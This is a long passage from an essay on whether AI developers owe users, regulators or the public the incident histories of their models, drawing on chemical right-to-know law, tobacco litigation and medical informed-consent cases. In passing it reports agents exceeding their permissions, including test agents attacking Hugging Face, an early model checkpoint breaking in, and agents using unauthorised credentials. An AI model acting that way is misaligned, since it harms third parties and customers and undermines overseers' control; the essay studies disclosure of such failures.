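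Those who think developers owe users the record believe that users have a claim to it, which means the developer has a duty to provide it and wrongs users by staying silent. The right could also include a power, which would let a customer oblige the developer to hand over the record by asking for it, and an immunity, which would prevent the developer from removing the right through its terms of service.

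Users currently have very few legal claims to incident histories, so the arguments below are mainly moral. A claim can be moral without being legal. American unions, for example, argued that workers were entitled to know which chemicals they handled, years before any federal rule required employers to tell them. If the arguments below succeed, they are also reasons to change the law.

The philosopher Lani Watson, in *The Right to Know* (2021), uses the term "epistemic rights" for rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. One of her examples is the right to know the results of a medical test. It is easy to see why a doctor owes a patient those results, because they are about the patient and the doctor has them. A model's incident history is not about any particular user, so users need a different reason to claim it from the developer. *Santa, socials, and secrets* (2025) applies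 Watson's framework to social media platforms and concludes that the framework is compatible with contrasting transparency requirements. Epistemic rights alone therefore don't settle how much an AI developer must reveal, or to whom.

### Exposure to risk

One argument that users are owed the record is that they bear some of the risk. Anyone who gives an agent passwords, files or authority to act may suffer if it exceeds its instructions. People have a claim to know about the risks that others' products expose them to. The developer has the evidence about this risk and so, on this argument, owes it to users. Supporters of the right to know about chemicals made a similar argument. Senator Daniel Dalton, who chaired a New Jersey Legislature hearing on a right-to-know bill, opened it by speaking of citizens' right to learn the health effects of toxic substances to which they might be exposed.

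Some consumers already let AI agents log in to their bank accounts with their credentials, according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*, which relies on reporting by Axios. Some agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and the banks were struggling to tell which activity customers had authorised. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI Agent Act would require agents with access to email, shopping accounts or credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, must put their clients' interests first and often have to tell them about facts that affect those interests. A developer under a similar duty might have to tell users about an agent's past failures.

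Businesses also face legal risks. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes one large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026 could make both the businesses that run agents and the companies that build them civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. A developer that passes a risk to its customers by contract has a weak case for withholding evidence about that risk.

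The nearest legal precedent is *Hazard Communication* (1983), a rule on workplace chemicals from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It requires chemical manufacturers and importers to assess the hazards of their products and send the information to employers on labels and data sheets. Employers must pass it on to their workers and train them. OSHA reasoned that many employers and workers did not know that hazardous chemicals were present, and that nobody can design protection against an unknown hazard. AI developers could similarly tell the companies that deploy a model about its containment failures, and those companies would then tell the staff who work with it.

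OSHA's advisory committee had recommended labels, data sheets and training in 1975. The agency published a proposal in January 1981, in the last days of the Carter administration, and withdrew it under President Reagan less than four weeks later. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Chemical Hazards to Reduce Workplace Health and Safety Risks*, unions then turned to the states, and industry groups came to prefer one federal standard to differing state laws. The resulting rule covered only manufacturing until the courts made the government extend it to other industries.

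OSHA also had evidence of large-scale harm. A survey estimated that 25 million workers, one in four, were potentially exposed to hazards, and the agency counted more than 174,000 reported illnesses in 1977 and 1978 that chemicals had probably caused. There is no comparable evidence that containment failures have harmed users, so the exposure argument currently depends mainly on what agents could do with their access.

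A data sheet describes what a chemical can do, not the accidents it has caused at a particular factory. It therefore supports a right to a warning more than a right to a record. But workers can get records under other federal rules. eCFR's *Employee involvement* gives employees, former employees and their representatives the right to see the injury and illness log for any establishment where the employee has worked. The employer must supply a free copy by the end of the next business day. OSHA's *Access to employee exposure and medical records* gives employees access to relevant records of their exposure and health.

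The injury log is a good model for an incident history because people can ask for it before they have been hurt. Employees can also get the detailed report of their own injury, while a union representative who requests reports gets only the part describing what happened. Employees have no right to the log of a workplace where they have never worked. For AI, the equivalent would be a customer's right to the history of the version they use, and perhaps of closely related versions, but not to a record of every failure in the developer's laboratory.

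The exposure argument is stronger for some users than for others. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, proposes lighter controls for an assistant that summarises a memo than for an agent that can log in to production systems or make purchases. The same distinction makes sense for disclosure, so a company whose agent can change its payroll has a much stronger claim to the record than someone who only uses a chatbot.

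Outsiders like Hugging Face have at least as good a claim as users to know about the risk. Hugging Face had given OpenAI's test agents no access, yet it was more exposed to them than most of OpenAI's customers were. Developers usually cannot identify such outsiders in advance, so only public disclosure would reach them in time.

### Fair dealing with buyers

Under the principle of fair dealing, a seller who knows of a serious defect that the buyer cannot discover ought to disclose it. A tendency to exceed permissions is a serious defect in an agent, and buyers cannot discover it when the evidence comes from the developer's private tests. A developer that knows of such a tendency should therefore tell customers before they pay, and should tell existing subscribers if it finds out later.

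Cardiff University's blog post *With the intent to defraud or mislead* argues that Purdue Pharma violated epistemic rights by withholding what it knew about its painkiller OxyContin. The company marketed the drug as giving twelve hours of relief, although for many patients it worked for only eight. Patients could have noticed that the relief wore off early, but not that the company already had evidence of the problem.

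*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, discusses a longer case of withheld knowledge. From 1954, tobacco companies funded public statements that emphasised uncertainty about the harm from smoking, while their private research supported the link to disease. The companies were later sued over this, and the report puts the payments due in the first 25 years of a 1998 settlement at between $200 billion and $240 billion.

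The tobacco case also shows how little a warning can convey. In 1966, the first US regulation of the industry required cigarette packs to carry a one-line warning that the product might be hazardous to smokers' health. Companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and had opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packs. Bommasani and Singer's team argue that the line failed to give consumers the broader evidence that the companies had. An AI developer could similarly satisfy a weak duty to warn with a sentence in its terms of service stating that agents may behave unexpectedly.

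This history supports telling users more than a vague sentence, but it doesn't show that they need every internal document. A blunter warning might have served most smokers better than the research. The report recommends making developers' knowledge accessible to "policymakers and external experts", and says independent checks are necessary because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. It also says the comparison is not meant to equate the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco or oil companies. Unlike the tobacco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several failures without a court order, though often late.

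Fair dealing covers anyone who pays for a model, including a consumer who never gives it access to anything important. It applies less clearly to people who use a free version, since they have bought nothing, though the developer may still benefit from their data or attention. Companies that build products on a model have a particularly good claim to the record, because they cannot deal fairly with their own customers if the developer has withheld it.

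The seller's duty to disclose depends on what would matter to the purchase. That would exclude a failed experiment unrelated to the product, but it could include the cause of a failure, the versions affected and any fix. Jack Nelson of Ivanti suggested to IT Brew that CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, would be a useful, if imperfect, guide to what a disclosure should accomplish. A CVE entry is much shorter than an investigator's file, but it would give customers more information than most of the AI disclosures Manifold Security reviewed, because few of those named the exact version.

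Because the duty comes from the sale, this argument gives users a claim that the general public does not share. In practice the difference may be small, since a notice to millions of subscribers would soon become public. It is harder to decide whether a test failure is a defect in the product, because that depends on how much a past failure reveals about the model in use. A later section examines this.

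### Complicity in harm to others

Some users may worry more about what an agent does to other people. Their subscriptions help pay for the developer's research, and their instructions send its agents into other people's systems. People have an interest in not contributing to harm, and they cannot act on that interest if they don't know about the harm. On this argument, the developer should tell its users when its models have harmed others.

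A subscriber to a model provides a tiny share of its developer's revenue and has no control over the developer's tests. A company that sends an agent to collect information from websites is much closer to the harm if the agent breaks into one, because the company set the task. The law takes a similar view, according to Dickinson Wright, which notes that a leading summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a business cannot easily blame the software.

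The complicity argument would also justify disclosing different parts of the record. Exposure and fair dealing give users little reason to ask about the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since no customer will ever use it. But customers' money may have helped pay for the model, so complicity gives them some reason to know. They would need to know who was harmed, how badly, and whether the developer put things right, but not the technical details of the cause or any near misses.

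One objection is that silence protects users from blame, since people are not usually at fault for harm they had no reason to expect. A defender can answer that users also want to avoid contributing to harm. Dickinson Wright expects plaintiffs to argue that companies deployed agents which they "knew or should have known" were risky. Some business customers might therefore prefer not to receive an incident history, since having one would make it harder to deny that they knew. This is a reason to supply the record on request instead of sending it to everybody, although a company that could have asked for it and didn't may still lose on the claim that it should have known.

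The argument from complicity is also too broad if it rests on users' payments. A supermarket's customers help pay for its lorries, but few people would say the supermarket owes each of them a log of road accidents. The argument is more convincing for users who direct agents to act on other people's systems. Those users have a claim that the public lacks, but it is mostly a claim to a warning that would help them prevent the next incident.

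### Accountability to the public

Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) criticises how Anthropic handled Mythos, which could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided alone which partners would help fix the flaws and what to tell everyone else. The essay's criticism concerns who made these decisions as much as whether they were right.

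This complaint rests on the argument that those who hold power over the public must answer to it. AI developers hold such power if their models can disrupt systems people depend on. The public cannot demand an explanation for events it has never heard of, so developers owe it a record of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this reasoning. The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026) quotes him as saying that the public needs a stake in the technology and that regulation gives it a say. His support for regulation does not necessarily mean he supports publishing every incident.

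Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so at OpenAI's discretion. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their proposal for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new body could compel evidence and tell the public what happened, though the law would protect certain confidential information. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, also called for companies and the government to share more about incidents with the public (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

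The California report's account of the energy industry supports this argument better than the one from fair dealing. A 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and warned of melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Many of the people at risk had never bought the companies' fuel, so informing customers alone would not have been enough.

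Congress gave the public a right of this kind in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* summarises its main provisions:

- Facilities must immediately report accidental releases of listed chemicals above set quantities to state, tribal and local officials. They must follow up with a detailed written report, which the emergency planning bodies make available to the public.
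- Facilities that store hazardous chemicals must give data sheets and inventories to emergency planners and the local fire department.
- Larger industrial users of more than 600 toxic chemicals must report their releases every year.

Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, explains that the annual reports go into a public database and that ordinary citizens can get the information without a government body acting for them. They don't have to live near the factory or buy its products. A company can keep a chemical's specific identity secret in some reports if it justifies this to the EPA, but not in a notice of an emergency release. The state laws on AI incidents, by contrast, keep individual reports confidential.

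The 1986 Act does not give the public a right to everything. Its emergency provision applies when a chemical crosses the facility's boundary, so a spill that stays inside is not reportable under that provision. An equivalent rule for AI would make a report public when an agent reached someone else's system, but would leave out near misses that the sandbox contained. In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky goes further and proposes a public register of serious near misses. Each entry would describe the failure, how someone detected it, what the organisation changed and whether the system remains in use. But he would publish only standardised summaries, not raw case files, and send the fuller reports to regulators.

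The accountability argument justifies publishing more of the record than the other arguments do, because the public has reason to examine internal models and patterns across companies. But users can claim this broader record only as members of the public, since a customer's claim covers only what matters to the purchase.

Congress passed the 1986 Act only after a disaster. In December 1984, a toxic release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,500 people and injured over 200,000, by Wolf's figures. Nine months later, a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, left more than 150 people needing medical attention. Plant officials had not told local authorities because they did not believe the gas would leave the site. The EPA then counted more than 6,900 toxic releases in the United States over the previous five years, with 135 deaths.

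Grassroots campaigns had already won state and local right-to-know laws, but industry and the Reagan administration's EPA opposed the federal disclosure provisions. No containment failure of 2026 has caused harm on anything like the scale of Bhopal. The state AI laws may also create less pressure for public disclosure than the state chemical laws did. Chemical companies that wanted a uniform federal rule faced states that had already given workers a right to information, while AI developers could ask Congress to replace the laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single standard and still keep their incident reports confidential.

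## What informed consent to using an AI model would require

An argument from consent goes further than the argument from exposure, because it implies that a user who clicked "I agree" may not have validly consented to using a model if the developer withheld something important about it. Courts and philosophers have developed most of their ideas about valid consent in disputes over medicine, so the medical rules are the natural place to start.

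Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. For example, a surgeon who cuts a patient without it commits battery. It is less obvious what an AI user permits. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe lets the developer process the question and not much else, whereas a company that connects an agent to its payroll system allows what would otherwise be an intrusion. The parallel with surgery is therefore much closer for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot subscription looks more like an ordinary commercial transaction, and in most of those, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the law does not require sellers to disclose all relevant information or to verify that buyers understand it.

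### The elements of consent, and what doctors must disclose

Tom Beauchamp and Ruth Faden helped to make patients' autonomy the usual justification for informed consent. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, list five elements that writers on medical ethics commonly use:

- Disclosure: the person receives the relevant information.
- Understanding: the person grasps it.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the decision.
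- Competence: the person is able to make such a decision.
- Authorisation: the person actually gives permission.

A developer that published a model's incident history would be disclosing information to users, not obtaining their consent. Doctors have often confused the two. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, only 26% indicated that informed consent had something to do with a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment.

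Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of others' control. The other is approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful 15-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation and still be too young for the hospital to accept her signature. An adult who signs the form without reading it gives the hospital the approval it needs, but hardly an autonomous authorisation. Most people accept software terms in the same way.

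Doctors cannot disclose everything, so courts need a test for what they must tell patients. Under the professional standard, doctors must disclose what doctors customarily disclose. Under the reasonable-person standard, they must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant to the decision. The best-known American case on the reasonable-person standard is Canterbury v. Spence (1972), in which a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old patient that back surgery carried a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. Doctors must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment.

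The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). An obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. This happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

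The professional standard would entitle AI users to very little information at present, because developers set the custom and rarely tell users about containment failures directly. The reasonable-person standard does not depend on custom, but its requirements vary with how a model is used. Montgomery's attention to the particular patient could help a bank that asks a developer about unauthorised access before signing a contract, but it would hardly help one of several million subscribers, whose individual worries the developer has no way of knowing.

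### Whether surgeons must disclose their own records

A model's incident history is more like a surgeon's track record than a list of side effects, because it describes how that particular model has behaved. American courts have disagreed about whether patients are entitled to know a surgeon's track record.

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (Abrahamson, 1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that informed consent can require a surgeon to disclose his experience and how his risks compare with those of other surgeons. Donna Johnson had an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, at the rear of her brain. Richard Kokemoor operated on it in 1990, and although the operation was a technical success, it left her unable to walk. She said he had told her he had performed such surgery "dozens" of times. He had operated on aneurysms at that site twice, and never on a large one like hers. He had also put the risk of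 death or serious impairment at 2%. Her experts said that one of the world's best aneurysm surgeons had reported 10.7%, and that the figure for someone with Kokemoor's experience would be close to 30%. The Mayo Clinic, which had more experienced surgeons, was 90 miles away.

Kokemoor disputed parts of this, and his experts put the risk at 5–10%. His main legal argument was that doctors must disclose the risks of a treatment, not the risks of a particular doctor. The court replied that the duty depends on what a reasonable person would need to know. Suppose an operation generally carries a 10% risk of paralysis or death, but a 40% risk with an inexperienced surgeon. Abrahamson thought it illogical to make the surgeon disclose the 10%, which would tell the patient almost nothing, but not the 40%.

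Kokemoor also warned that a duty to mention better surgeons would have no logical limit. Abrahamson answered that a referral would be irrelevant in most cases, and that the decision would not always require doctors to give comparative statistics. Johnson's case was unusual because she had strong evidence that the surgeon's experience made a large difference.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Duttry v. Patterson* (Cappy, 2001). Cloma Duttry said she had asked her surgeon how often he performed the operation she needed for cancer of the oesophagus, and he had answered about once a month. She wanted to show the jury that he had performed it nine times in five years. The court held that a surgeon's experience is irrelevant to informed consent, which in Pennsylvania had always concerned the nature, seriousness and possible results of the operation itself.

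The court added that Duttry's question made no difference. A fact is material if a reasonable person would wish to know it, whether or not the patient asks. She also had other remedies, because a patient can sue an inexperienced surgeon for negligence and a dishonest one for misrepresentation. Justice Nigro, dissenting, could not see how a patient could have given informed consent when her surgeon had grossly exaggerated his experience.

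Both courts referred to what a reasonable person would want to know, so they differed mainly over whether the patient was deciding about an operation or about an operation by this particular surgeon. The legal basis of the claim may partly explain the split. Wisconsin allowed patients to sue for negligence, while Pennsylvania treated the lack of consent as battery, an unwanted touching. FindLaw's *Health Law Legislation* notes that a Pennsylvania patient could win damages even after a successful operation without complications. A remedy that severe gives judges a reason to keep the duty to disclose narrow.

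Later legislation narrowed the difference between the two states' laws. Pennsylvania's 2002 malpractice reform allows an informed-consent claim against a physician who knowingly misrepresents their experience. In 2013, Wisconsin replaced its reasonable-patient standard with one based on what a reasonable physician would disclose. The two opinions are therefore more useful for their reasoning than as statements of current law.

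Abrahamson's reasoning suits AI agents better, because the distinction between the operation and the surgeon has no clear equivalent for them. A company that buys an agent is paying for the performance of a particular model version. But Johnson had evidence of how much her surgeon's inexperience raised the risk. A list of containment failures doesn't show how likely such failures are in a customer's office, so a court that agreed with Abrahamson might still find the list alone immaterial.

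The two opinions differ less about lies. Cappy left Duttry free to pursue a claim for misrepresentation, so his reasoning would not protect a developer that gave a false answer to a customer who asked about past failures. The disagreement matters most when the customer did not ask and the developer did not mention the failures.

### A consumer who asks questions

Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for recipes and letters and has not connected it to any of her accounts. The developer has disclosed nothing to her about containment failures, but a reasonable person in her position probably wouldn't attach much significance to them. The chatbot may give her bad advice, but it can't log in to her bank. The answer could change if she lets the same app read her email or make purchases.

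She more clearly lacks understanding, since she almost certainly has not read the terms. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) concludes that such documents secure formal consent but are not reliably clear enough for people to evaluate what they are accepting. Adding a paragraph about past incidents would do little to help. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which concerns people whose data developers use, argues that even extended technical documentation is unlikely to help these people, because most lack the expertise to work out what it means for them. Hine, in *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems*, adds that companies have little incentive to inform users adequately.

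Some philosophers think unread terms are less of a problem than this suggests. In *Online consent*, Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) extend to internet users the right not to know, which some bioethicists grant to patients. They argue that if a patient may refuse beneficial surgery, she may also refuse information, since going without information is usually less dangerous. Someone who chooses not to read a privacy policy can therefore still validly accept it. This seems right for a consumer who would rather not read an incident history. But if the developer hasn't published one, she has had no chance to decline it and so hasn't exercised a right not to know.

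The other elements raise fewer problems. She is an adult, though many people who use chatbots for homework are not. Her choice is reasonably voluntary because she could use another chatbot or a cookery book. She may give her authorisation just by continuing to use the chatbot, since *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that American courts often treat continued use of a website or app as implicit consent to its terms.

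Her consent is therefore poor by medical standards, but she may not need better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a busy nurse who takes blood from a patient who knows little about the procedure. The nurse does not owe the patient a long explanation of the needle's risks, because they are remote and minor. Consent needs more care when the risk and impact are greater.

### A company that gives an agent access

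A wholesaler has much more at stake when it connects an agent to its accounts and its suppliers' websites so that the agent can pay invoices and chase late deliveries. Its finance director would reasonably want to know whether this version of the model had ever used credentials nobody had given it, which safeguards were running at the time, and what the developer had changed since. She would have little use for a thousand raw transcripts. Disclosures often omit the facts she needs, including the exact model version.

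A wholesaler may employ security staff who would understand an incident report better than most consumers. Competence to consent depends on who speaks for the company, because a sales manager with a company card may connect an agent to systems that he doesn't understand and has no authority to open. How voluntary the consent is depends on the company's size, since a large bank can negotiate terms and ask for records, while a small wholesaler usually has to accept the standard contract or go without the product.

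Authorisation is the hardest element for this user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single task may set off a cascade of smaller actions involving several services and other agents, with no person present. If the agent asked permission for each one, staff would soon approve requests without thinking, as people do with cookie banners. The agent could instead ask only when it departs from its expected path, but researchers have not settled on a threshold. The Mythos 5 break-in showed that a customer also can't count on the agent to recognise every departure.

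The agent may also make agreements for the company. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a formal way to record agents' consent to terms, notes that under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person behind it, even if that person is unaware of it. The wholesaler could be bound by a supplier's terms that nobody at the company had seen.

Even with full disclosure, the wholesaler can only accept the risk of a containment failure. It cannot authorise one, because an agent in a containment failure has by definition exceeded its permissions. Johnson could similarly have accepted a 30% risk of serious impairment without giving her surgeon permission to operate carelessly. A developer that tells customers about past failures therefore has a better claim that they accepted a known risk.

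### An employee or patient whose institution chose the model

A clerk at the wholesaler has to work with the agent because her employer bought it, and a patient may find that his clinic uses one to analyse his scans. Strictly speaking, the employer and the clinic are the users, since they chose the model. Anything the developer discloses will normally go to them, so the clerk and the patient will hear of it only if the employer or clinic passes it on.

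*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that when an agent helps to make a diagnosis, the clinic should explain this in the patient's own language. The patient should hear that a computer system has analysed the data, that it relies on learned patterns and not on a clinician's individual judgement, and that he may ask for a human to review the result. A health worker can say this aloud, which the paper recommends over a long technical form. The explanation covers how the clinic reaches its decision, but not the model's past failures. A patient could understand it in a minute, but he would probably need a clinician's help to understand an incident history. If he is a child or too ill to decide, someone else will have to consent for him.

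Voluntariness looks weak for both of them, but lacking a good alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very sick person whose only hope is an extremely unpleasant drug. Doctors may clearly treat her if she agrees. One response is that consent is involuntary only if the offer itself unfairly removes options. On this view, a patient can validly agree to an AI diagnosis at a remote clinic that has no specialist. His agreement would be worth less if the clinic had a specialist but refused to let him see her until he accepted the AI diagnosis.

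The clerk has not authorised anything, because she is only following her employer's instructions, and Beauchamp and Faden require more for an autonomous authorisation than complying with somebody else's arrangement. An incident history might help her supervise the agent, so she has some claim to it under the argument from exposure. But having it would not make her a consenting user, because she would still have no say in whether the agent runs. The patient's right to a human review supports his consent more than a longer disclosure would, because it gives him a choice.

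### When the model or the evidence changes

A patient can withdraw consent to an operation at any time before it starts, but someone who has signed a contract to sell a car is bound by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that medical consent may therefore serve to give patients continuing control, not just a single decision. Users have less control under software terms. They can leave if they dislike a change, but if they stay, a court may conclude that they have accepted it, which is fair only if they know about the change.

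A developer may replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name. The customer is then using a version she never agreed to, which may behave differently. Companies that build on a model can often keep a fixed version until the developer retires it, but people who use a chat app usually get whatever version the developer is currently serving.

New evidence about a model can also emerge after people have agreed to use it. Anthropic did not learn until August 2026 of the January break-in by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Bioethicists generally accept that a patient can give informed consent to a treatment even if it has a side effect that no one has discovered yet. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's ignorance of the break-in did not undermine the consent of people who signed up for Opus 4.6 in the spring. But once Anthropic knew, if the break-in was material to those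 customers, they needed to hear of it to give informed consent to further use.

Developers would have good reason to ask for consent again when an agent gains new permissions, when a new version takes over an agent's access to a customer's systems, or when they discover a serious failure in the version a customer is running. They shouldn't ask after every update, because customers would stop reading the requests. The wholesaler would also need a practical way to refuse. If it has rebuilt its accounts department around the agent, it may be unable to stop using it within a month, but it could cut the agent's permissions the same day.

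*Anumati* describes a related problem in which the websites and services an agent uses may change their policies while the agent continues under the old ones. The company's legal exposure then grows without anyone noticing. Notices from the developer would not solve this, because the developer may not know about the changes either.

### Consent without full information

Beauchamp and Faden warn that nobody could ever give valid consent if it required full disclosure and complete understanding. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) build a different account of consent around this difficulty. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. On their account, people use consent to waive particular rights and obligations in limited ways. A patient who agrees to an operation waives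 her right not to be cut, but only for that operation.

On this view, the wholesaler waives its claim that outsiders must stay out of its accounts, so that the agent can pay invoices and chase deliveries. It keeps its claim that nobody may read its staff's medical records. To waive the first claim, it needs to know which protection it is giving up and for what purpose, but not how the model works or everything that has gone wrong in the developer's laboratory.

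The waiver account is compatible with a concern for autonomy. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, for example, describes consent as an autonomous authorisation that lifts a protection in a precisely limited way.

*Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer* quotes conditions about honesty that O'Neill had earlier added. Patients must be neither coerced nor deceived, must be able to judge that they are not, and must have easy access to more specific information behind each layer they receive. A developer could meet the last condition with a one-sentence notice that a version has exceeded its permissions in testing, linked to a one-page summary that links to a fuller report. Most customers would read only the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manson and O'Neill argue that patients need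 only ready access to the relevant information in case they come to suspect abuse.

This is a good reply to the claim that consent requires the whole incident history, but a weaker defence of saying nothing. A doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk ought to explain it again, even if the doctor has deceived nobody. Critics argue that preventing deception and abuse cannot account for this duty. Similarly, a developer might learn from support requests that customers believe its agent cannot exceed its permissions. If the developer knows otherwise, it ought to correct them, whether or not it caused the mistake.

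O'Neill's condition that people can judge whether somebody is deceiving them is also hard to meet for AI. A customer who reads an incident summary can't tell what the developer has left out, because the developer holds the logs. So although Manson and O'Neill's account reduces how much a developer has to tell users, it gives users a reason to want somebody else to check what the developer tells them.

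### Why users cannot consent for other people

People can waive only their own claims. The wholesaler may let an agent into its own accounts, but it cannot authorize the agent to enter a supplier's private records. Agreement from OpenAI's customers could not have made the attack on Hugging Face permissible, however well informed they had been.

The need to protect others from serious harm can also override the right not to know, as Chomanski and Lauwaert accept. They defend unread privacy policies partly because these do not generally carry substantial risks to innocent third parties, but the terms for a powerful agent may well do so. A company that sends an agent into other people's systems should probably not be free to ignore evidence that the agent breaks into them. If so, the company has a duty to find out, which it can fulfil only if the developer makes the evidence available.

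*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never interacted with it. Asking the bystanders is rarely possible, since nobody can list them in advance. Societies don't usually handle such risks through individual consent. A change to traffic regulations can greatly affect the number of accidents, yet few people think every citizen has to agree to it. Lawmakers decide which risks drivers may impose on others, and courts decide who pays when something goes wrong. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests that harm to third parties is perhaps better understood as a product liability issue.

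Consent may also be a poor safeguard against technical risks to users themselves. In research on anonymised health records, the main danger is a security breach, and few patients could reliably assess that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that legal and technical protections may serve them better than a consent form. Such protections would probably also serve consumers better than consent when the risk is a containment failure, but this is less true for companies that can judge a report of past failures and restrict an agent's access.

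Consent therefore supports a fairly narrow claim to disclosure. It entitles users to material facts about what an agent might do with the access they grant it, and the claim is strongest for those who grant the most. It does not entitle them to hear about incidents that affect only other people's safety. A claim to that information would have to rest on complicity or public accountability. Many incidents are relevant both to users' own access and to other people's safety. A model that uses a stranger's credentials without permission might also misuse its customer's, and a company whose agent fills in official forms would want to know that a model had submitted real visa applications by mistake.

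## The case for telling regulators and affected parties, not users

The usual reason for sending incident reports to regulators and affected organisations, but not to users, is to reduce containment failures. A developer is more likely to prevent the next failure if somebody notices the last one early, describes it frankly, and tells people who can act on it. Supporters fear that developers who expect their customers to read every report will look for fewer failures and describe them more vaguely, making everybody less safe, including the customers. Some supporters separately argue that a record of past failures would mislead users about the model they now have.

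Under this position, developers in 2026 should have told affected parties sooner and in more detail than they did. Users would count as affected parties if an agent got into their files or accounts without permission. But customers whose systems the agent never reached would not be owed a report just because they use the same model.

### Who would receive what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort safety information by who should receive it:

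- Information about development and deployment, such as the design of a model still in training, would go only to government.
- Information about risks and harms, including test results, incidents and near misses, would go to government, other developers and independent experts.
- Information about mitigations, such as monitoring and security procedures, would go to the same three groups. It would cover occasions when those procedures did not work.

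A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, so no company could benefit from its rivals' honesty while hiding its own failures. The experts would come from universities and civil society and would have to be able to keep the information secure. The proposal does not include users among the recipients. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors also worked, so the proposal may partly reflect a developer's view of the problem.

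Each of these recipients can do something that most users cannot. A government can propose further tests, and another developer can check whether its own sandboxes have the same weakness. Anthropic made a similar check when it searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure, although that disclosure was a public post, not a private warning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing private channel, an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. How the companies use the agreement is unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has prevented anything.

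Reporting to governments also has gaps, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for reporting. EU rules do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons between developers. Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to failures during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix what went wrong. The brief also suggests trying out "safe harbours", which would give developers some legal protection if they reported early and candidly.

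Other proposals would also send incident reports to governments. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also require public reports on new models and override some state laws on incident reporting. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a suggestion to require companies to report deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but keep reporting of near misses voluntary. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants countries to try sharing incident reports on a small scale before they design anything larger, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

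### Whether experts can protect users

Airline passengers do not read maintenance records before boarding, and few would be safer if they did. They rely on inspectors who understand the records and can ground the aircraft. A regulator can also insist on better answers, as the EU's AI Office did after judging OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient, while a dissatisfied customer could do little except cancel the subscription.

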